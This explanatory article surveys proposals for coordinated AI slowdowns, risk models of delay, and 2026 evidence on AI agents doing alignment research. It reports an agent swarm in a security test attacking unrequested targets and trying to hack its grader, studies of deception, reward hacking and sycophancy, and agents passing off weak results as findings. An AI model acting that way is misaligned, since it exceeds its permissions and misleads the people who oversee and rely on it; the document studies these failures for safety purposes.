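# Coordinated AI slowdowns to buy time for alignment research

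## What the proposal is and which views of alignment lead to it

A coordinated AI slowdown is an agreement among the companies and countries that build the most capable AI systems to improve them more slowly for a limited time. Its advocates want to use much of that time for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when nobody can check what the systems do. That last case is the hardest because developers cannot correct behavior that people cannot evaluate. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person can read it and rate it poorly, and the developers can use that rating to train the next version. Nobody can do this for a system that works faster than people can follow, or whose research its developers do not understand.

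Calls to pause AI go back at least to a 2023 open letter. In 2026, leaders and employees of AI companies took up a version of the idea as their systems began to do more of the work of building the next ones.

### Terms

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in how fast the most capable AI systems, "the frontier", improve. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capability stops rising for a time. "Pacing" is the 2026 word for a slowdown, and people who use it often want to avoid the word "pause". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, though he accepted that it means going slower than his company otherwise could.

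*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formalizes these terms in a model of two companies. Each company picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* that is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Once that system exceeds the threshold by a distance *D*, there is a risk in every period, and a larger *D* never makes it smaller. A company at the threshold can stay there without risk by developing at speed *g*. A company that has raced past it has to pause for a time *D*/*g* until the threshold catches up.

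If the threshold rises a quarter as fast as capability does in a race, a company that has overshot it by six months of racing needs a two-year pause. The company runs some risk throughout the pause because the system it has already built remains ahead of the threshold. Treating *g* as constant is a simplification, and much of the argument over when to slow down depends on whether alignment research speeds up as the models improve.

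Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. It comes up throughout the debate because one leading proposal would slow development by capping the compute that companies may use for AI research.

The most common names for the stages of capability at which a slowdown might start come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. An Automated Coder fully automates software engineering. Top-expert AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes it as able to automate nearly all white-collar work. People who propose to slow down at "human level" usually mean top-expert AI. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at virtually every task.

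The takeoff period is the time between the Automated Coder and top-expert AI. Many forecasters expect very fast progress during this period because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats this as a matter of degree. At the mild end, companies have for years let models write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to understand the process.

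### How hard people think alignment is

A delay of a few years could be worth a great deal or almost nothing depending on how hard alignment is, and alignment researchers disagree widely about that. The usual three-way split comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques of the day are "already largely sufficient for alignment". Those techniques were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles in place of some of those ratings. In the intermediate scenario, alignment requires substantial further work. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can align advanced AI.

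Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds a finer scale on it. On this view, alignment research moves up the scale, and each advance makes a good outcome likely even if alignment turns out to be a little harder.

When considering a slowdown, it helps to restate the scale of alignment difficulty in years. Some people believe that alignment is nearly solved and that careful engineering will finish the job. Others hold the moderate-difficulty view that companies racing at full speed will probably fail to solve alignment, but that some extra years of work could be enough. On the hard view, alignment will take decades, or a science that does not yet exist. This is milder than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which alignment has no solution and delay can only postpone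 the consequences.

Each of these beliefs has supporters today. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said when the easy end would be right: he expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. People disagree about whether that condition holds for systems that can hide what they are doing. At the difficult end, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, argues in *AGI Ruin* that with current techniques, developers are not on course even to make human extinction less than nearly certain. He would be satisfied with a system that had less than an even chance of killing a billion people, because he thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting that far.

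The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate what such beliefs imply for the value of delay. Each cell gives the probability that developers align the first superintelligent systems, given a certain number of extra years.

| Belief about alignment | No extra time | 2 extra years | 10 extra years | 30 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Needs years of hard work (moderate difficulty) | 35% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
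| Needs decades or a new science | 2% | 4% | 15% | 60% |

Two extra years add thirty points on the moderate-difficulty view and two points on either of the others. People who think the problem is nearly solved have little left to gain, while those who think it needs a new science see two years as a small part of the time required. The latter therefore have reason to want a halt lasting decades, or to treat a short pause mainly as a step toward a long one.

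Few people are certain which view is right, but even for someone who is unsure, most of the benefit of delay comes from the moderate view. Suppose someone gives the moderate view a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Two extra years then raise the overall chance of success by 16 percentage points, 15 of which come from the moderate view. Thirty extra years raise it by about 45 points, roughly a third of which come from the hard view. Proposals for a delay of a few years therefore appeal most to people who think the moderate view is fairly likely.

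The table leaves out the downsides of delay, and its figures hold only if people use the years well and no disaster happens during them. Delay has real downsides even for its advocates. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the table's top row, delaying such benefits by two years would improve safety by two points.

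### What the advocates of 2026 ask for

The broadest statement came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that companies and countries "may need the option to buy time", but that each is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers, who later numbered more than 1,300, include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

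The signers ask for the means to slow down later, and a person can support that without holding any particular belief about alignment. Their own views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, a figure he calls very approximate.

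Some signers want AI to progress more slowly than it would once AI research is automated, but still faster than it does today. Dean Ball, who signed, wrote that he and most of the signers he knows want only a temporary slowdown, during which AI would still improve "much faster than even today's rate". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him beside a forecast by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond. Hammond expects that once AI research is fully automated, a jump in capability that now takes three to six months will come at least every 24 hours. If companies limited themselves to one such jump a month, they would be going about thirty times slower than they could, but still three to six times faster than they do today. People who fear a freeze on AI progress and people who signed the letter may therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI would progress without a slowdown.

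Two months after the letter, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, he wrote, AI has been advancing drastically faster because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was that during an internal security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

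Amodei's essay presents the most optimistic form of the moderate-difficulty view. Its central claim is that if a slowdown gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and researchers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could hardly deceive, cheat or act on their own, and studying alignment on them was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Present models do show such behaviour, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

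His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
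3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Amodei does not want to halt training, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later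 ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics who also want a slowdown think Amodei underrates the problem. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as believing that excellent operations and moderate caution will suffice, and finds no explanation of why he thinks AI can be built safely. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the safety work. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the slowdown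 has to be international. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. Its preferred version, Plan A, is a verified US–China slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040.

Part of this dispute concerns how much risk is acceptable. In the table's invented numbers, two years on the moderate view raise the chance of success from 35 to 65 percent, a large improvement that still leaves about a one-in-three chance of failure. Reducing that chance to a few percent would take the longer slowdowns in the right-hand columns, unless the starting point is much better than the table assumes. Amodei's confidence requires either a better starting point or faster progress per year than Lifland expects.

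Altman has suggested another kind of slowdown, which would last as long as the safety work took. In a post of 30 November, which Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, with the limits rising as confidence in safety measures grows.

The value of all these proposals depends on what researchers would do with the time and how much of it they would have. Thomas's list of work includes far better tools for seeing what happens inside a model, stronger means of controlling systems that may be misaligned, and a large effort to have AI systems do alignment research themselves. A row of the table rises only if work of this kind succeeds. The figures for how much time there would be range from Anthropic's 14 days, through Amodei's year or two, to a delay until 2040,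 and the longer ones depend on rivals slowing down too.

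## How extra time is supposed to lower the risk

Advocates of a slowdown expect it to lower the risk because researchers keep learning during the delay, and what they learn makes later systems less dangerous. A delay does not make AI safer by itself, and the systems companies already have stay in use and can still do harm while companies hold off building stronger ones. How much a delay helps depends on how fast researchers learn and how dangerous it is to wait.

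In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts this trade-off into equations. The model covers the takeoff period and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Every AI system in it carries some danger, which safety research reduces, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's model has a threshold below which AI poses no risk.

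### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

A hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already. In the model it has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. A misaligned system has new chances to act against its developers' intentions every day, so this danger builds up with time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows in advance. It builds up with the capability gained, however long the gain takes. Gan compares the two to a climbing expedition, where each day spent high on the mountain and each stretch climbed is dangerous.

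Safety knowledge is what researchers have learned about aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them. It reduces state hazard and step hazard in the same proportion. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*) × e^(−*S*)

- *F* is the capability of the best system, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert AI.
- d*F*/d*t* is the speed at which capability rises, per month.
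- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard per month of a system with capability *F*, before any safety knowledge.
- *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, also before any safety knowledge. Multiplying it by the speed gives a hazard per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at 0. The factor e^(−*S*) is the fraction of the danger that remains, so every 0.69 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) halve the hazard.

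During a pause, capability stops rising, so d*F*/d*t* is zero and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains because people are still using the existing system. It depends on that system's capability and falls only as *S* grows. Pausing therefore carries little risk when the system is weak but can be dangerous when it is very capable.

The equation also implies that a company raises its total risk if it goes half as fast throughout the takeoff period and learns nothing from the slowdown. Its total step hazard stays the same, because it runs half the monthly step hazard for twice as many months. Its total state hazard doubles, because it spends twice as long at each level of capability. Slowing down lowers total risk only if the company gains enough safety knowledge to outweigh that extra exposure.

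### A twelve-month pause, worked through

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In that example, the takeoff period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Both percentages are the group's judgments.

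Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). Twelve months at 1 percent each, for example, add up to 0.12, which means a probability of about 11 percent. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose a company pauses for 12 months when it reaches the Automated Coder and continues its usual safety research, which uses 5 percent of its compute.

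1. Its researchers gain about 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or 1.03 units over the year. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.
2. After the pause, the company develops its systems just as it would have at full speed, but with the extra protection. The hazard of that period falls from 1.39 to about 0.49.
3. During the pause, the company runs only the state hazard of the Automated Coder. This starts at about 0.002 a month and adds about 0.02 over the year.

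The total is about 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The result matches the AI Futures Project's figure because Gan chose the rate of learning to make it match. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which applies the same equation to rival countries, lists the 75 and 40 percent as targets and the 0.086 as a value fitted to them. Gan also assumes that the risk cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause during which compute does not grow.

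The example shows what someone has to believe to expect a year's pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, but it isn't evidence that a pause would do so. They have to believe that each month of ordinary safety research removes about 8 percent of all later danger, and that the lessons still work on much stronger systems. The chance of success would rise from 25 to 60 percent in one year, so this is a fairly hopeful version of the moderate-difficulty view.

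Different assumptions about safety research give very different results. The table repeats the calculation with other rates of learning, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Rate of learning, relative to Gan's fitted value | Knowledge gained in 12 months | Later hazard that remains | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2.07 | 13% | 17% |
| Same | 1.03 | 36% | 40% |
| Half | 0.52 | 60% | 57% |
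| One tenth | 0.10 | 90% | 72% |
| Zero | 0 | 100% | 76% |

Many people also think the 75 percent is too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same one-year pause would lower it to about 10 percent. That is a similar cut in proportion, but it lowers the risk by 15 percentage points instead of 35.

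### When another month is worth it

Gan derives a test for whether extending a pause by a month lowers the risk. It does if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in that month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause. At the Automated Coder, *m* × *A* is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.12, while *w* is about 0.002, so the extra month removes some fifty times as much risk as it adds.

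Pausing becomes less worthwhile as capability rises. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff period, when the hazard climbs to 1.2 a month. By then the existing system is already dangerous, and little of the takeoff period remains in which new knowledge could reduce the risk. From about month 16 of 18, pausing adds more risk than it removes.

This last result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with top-expert AI, perhaps because a system at that level, if still under control, can help align its successors. Many advocates of a slowdown worry most about the superintelligence that comes afterwards. If the danger continues, late research has more of it left to reduce, and Gan finds that a late delay can then be worthwhile.

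Delay also fails to lower the risk if safety research is too weak. Gan proves that if safety research produces no knowledge, a permanent limit on the share of compute for capability research raises the total risk. In one example, such a limit lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months and adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

If compute keeps growing during a pause, the company can then move through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have, and so spend less time exposed at each. The table leaves out this effect. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast makes each step more dangerous, catching up after the pause could cancel the gain.

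Delay can also fail if what researchers learn does not carry over to later systems. The worked example assumes that everything they learn from the Automated Coder protects top-expert AI equally well. Gan tests a case where half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period. In this test, the company also moves its capability-research compute into safety research during a 12-month pause. The pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over, and by 44 if half does.

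Timing matters more if safety research also becomes more productive as models improve. If its productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to about month 9. But the later pause cuts the risk only slightly more, by 48 points instead of 45.

### Dangers that have nothing to do with the AI

Waiting can add risk even if existing AI systems are harmless. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, such as those from synthetic biology, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise.

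Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a precise version of this condition to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the yearly risk from everything else. Until then, each year of waiting raises the chance of success more than other dangers lower it.

Suppose the chance that a launch goes wrong falls by a fifth each year. If the background risk of human extinction is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the chance of failure falls to about half a percent. If the background risk is 2.5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only until the chance of failure falls to about 11 percent.

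The higher figure is roughly what an average person faces, with about 40 years left to live. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the distinction between state and step risk in a 2014 book, bases his 2026 analysis on the interests of people alive now. He counts deaths from age and disease as a harm of waiting, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, if the only choice were between launching at once and never launching, launching would give people a longer life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent.

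When Bostrom's model includes safety research, some delay is often best, though in most of his cases it lasts less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, never launching is best in his model.

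Bostrom also expects the value of research time to change. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the system, he assumes that safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, then somewhat more slowly for about a year, and then at a falling rate. Under these assumptions, it is often best to develop AI quickly and pause for a few months or years just before deploying it. In Gan's basic scenario, the earliest pause is best because knowledge accumulates at a steady rate and keeps its full value. Choosing between an early and a late pause requires knowing how much research on today's systems will apply to later ones.

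Extra time can also help developers find out whether a system is safe. Bostrom models this by adding tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Such tests often catch a system with a 95 percent risk, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

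Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets a low bar for launching largely because it counts only the interests of people alive today. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this ethical standpoint is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Someone who also cares about future generations would count extinction as a much greater loss and accept a longer delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

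### Why more time is not always better

In Gan's scenario, how a company uses a pause can matter as much as whether it pauses at all. If the company keeps the usual 5 percent of its compute on safety research, a 12-month pause leaves a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If it also moves its capability-research compute into safety, raising the safety share to 55 percent of all compute, the chance after 12 months is 15 percent. Researchers then learn only about twice as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute.

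A company could lower the risk even without a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In this scenario, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

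Plan A is a proposed US–China slowdown. One of its co-authors argues that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect measure of how much it reduces the risk, and that five years used well could do far more good than ten used badly.

The first is how much safety work AI systems can do. The co-author thinks solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. Many fast, capable AI systems doing research might do it in far less time. A company that pauses early, with weak systems, would get little of this help.

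The second is whether researchers study the right kind of system. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers would probably have had to throw away most of their safety work when the transformer arrived. This is an extreme case of the knowledge loss in Gan's model.

The third is the ability to accept a safety tax, the extra expense or lost performance that comes with a safer method. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets developers check it for signs of bad intentions. Future models may reason more efficiently in internal states that people cannot read. A company in a race might have to adopt this less readable method or fall behind. In a verified slowdown, all sides could agree to ban the method and use more compute to reach the same capability with readable reasoning. Gan's model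 does not include this effect because it holds *h*(*F*) and *k*(*F*) fixed, whereas a safer method would lower the danger of a system at a given capability.

The co-author gives rough personal estimates of the chance of a great future in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | 20% |
| A ten-year slowdown enforced by strict limits on compute, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
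| A ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |

The two slowdowns last equally long, and the estimated difference between them is larger than the difference between the cruder one and no slowdown. These estimates are guesses, and the 95 percent figure comes from the plan's own co-author, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The co-author also thinks a slowdown that starts too early or is badly governed can leave the world worse off, for instance by using up political support or a country's lead over its rivals, but that even a crude one is probably better than none.

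The crude version has no exception for safety research, on the assumption that regulators cannot tell it from capability research. Gan notes the same difficulty. Much useful safety work also makes models more capable, and a company could label ordinary development as safety research. The less able regulators are to check such labels, the more a slowdown has to rely on time alone.

The co-author's goals also conflict with each other. Developers have to build more capable systems to get more help from AI and to study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Each one adds a step hazard and raises the state hazard for as long as it is in use.

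## Whether AI systems can do the alignment research

Most proposals for a slowdown of a few years rely on AI systems to do a large share of the alignment research. Human researchers are scarce, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, could supply the missing labour. They already do well at research whose success a computer can score. Much alignment research can't be scored this way, and the evidence from 2026 that agents do it well is much weaker.

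### The plan, step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan before criticising it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The plan has four steps:

1. Developers build a system that can do experimental alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They check that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
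2. They run many copies of it, alongside human researchers, on the problem of aligning a somewhat stronger successor.
3. People check the findings and combine them into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the assessment is good enough, developers put the successor to work on aligning the system after it. They leave more of the research to AI each time.

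The hope is that each step is small enough for the current system to manage, so that a chain of such steps leads to systems that people could not align directly. Every handover has to be sound. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being sound, ten in a row would all be sound only about 60 percent of the time. A slowdown could improve those odds by keeping the steps small and giving people longer to check each one.

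OpenAI based its alignment plan on this idea in 2023, when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher of about human level. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly broke a promise to give the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it has an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could also work on alignment. The company added that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capability.

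Some people argue against slowing down because it would also delay the stronger AI systems needed to do alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, list this among the common arguments for one. The argument is strongest while existing systems are poor researchers. Once a system can do useful alignment work, developers can run more copies of it while they delay building the next one.

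### Research that a computer can score

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a problem in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours summed across the agents, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain then disappeared in production. The experiment had used very small models, so a nearly perfect score was weak evidence about the models Anthropic sells.

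Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested more carefully whether such gains carry over. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and check the scores. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and built on one another's code. The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

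The best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains held on the hidden benchmarks, on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, under Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The gains did not generalise when the agents could optimise only one benchmark. The failures also did not disappear. In two baseline runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

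Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The comparison favours the agents, because the participants could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

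The result is stronger evidence about cost than about speed. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. A developer can get more than a hundred tested ideas from agents for the price of one untested idea from a human, although the figure for the agents leaves out the chips that train the models.

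Another experiment comes close to the plan of having each system help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the audit covers the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

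### Research that only an expert can judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a much less defined task. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. One question was how well developers can control the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives have drifted from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper graded the result.

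The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

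Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents AI reviewers, which found many of the faults human experts later raised. Both agents responded by adding caveats to their papers rather than starting again. If AI systems can recognise bad research better than they can produce good research, developers could train them using AI reviews. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers can tell good work from bad or would reject everything.

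Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and that agent failed in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the study describes what agents could do in mid-2026 and may understate what they can do now.

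The newest evidence, from late October, is about building benchmarks, a task that alignment research depends on. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, asked agents to create benchmarks that test other research agents. The agents could run the whole process alone, but the benchmark they produced was too easy. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in making it, scored 98 out of 100. On two other benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 83 and 91 when the agents building them were given a one-sentence instruction, and 66 and 84 when they were given a detailed specification and a list of sources chosen by people. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the figure for unaided work comes from a single run.

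Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that human direction made little difference. Their agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own. This is probably because the agents had a reliable score to tell them which ideas worked. Li and colleagues' agents had to decide what was worth measuring, and a person's judgment helped a great deal with that. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He groups benchmark design with conceptual research, and thinks AI could plausibly automate the rest of experimental alignment work without also automating conceptual research.

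OpenAI's internal figures cover ordinary research work, which falls somewhere between these cases. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI judged success with an AI classifier and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

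### Why much of alignment has no score

Capabilities research is easier to test than alignment research. Developers can train a model, test whether it writes better code, and adjust the training, but nobody can safely deploy a possibly dangerous system to see whether it acts against them. Alignment researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call such work fuzzy, in contrast to crisp tasks like proving a theorem, where experts agree on whether an answer is right. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but they worry about those where human judgment is systematically wrong.

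Other sciences have survived bad judgment because experiments eventually corrected it. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, a mistake might not be exposed until a misaligned superintelligence is deployed.

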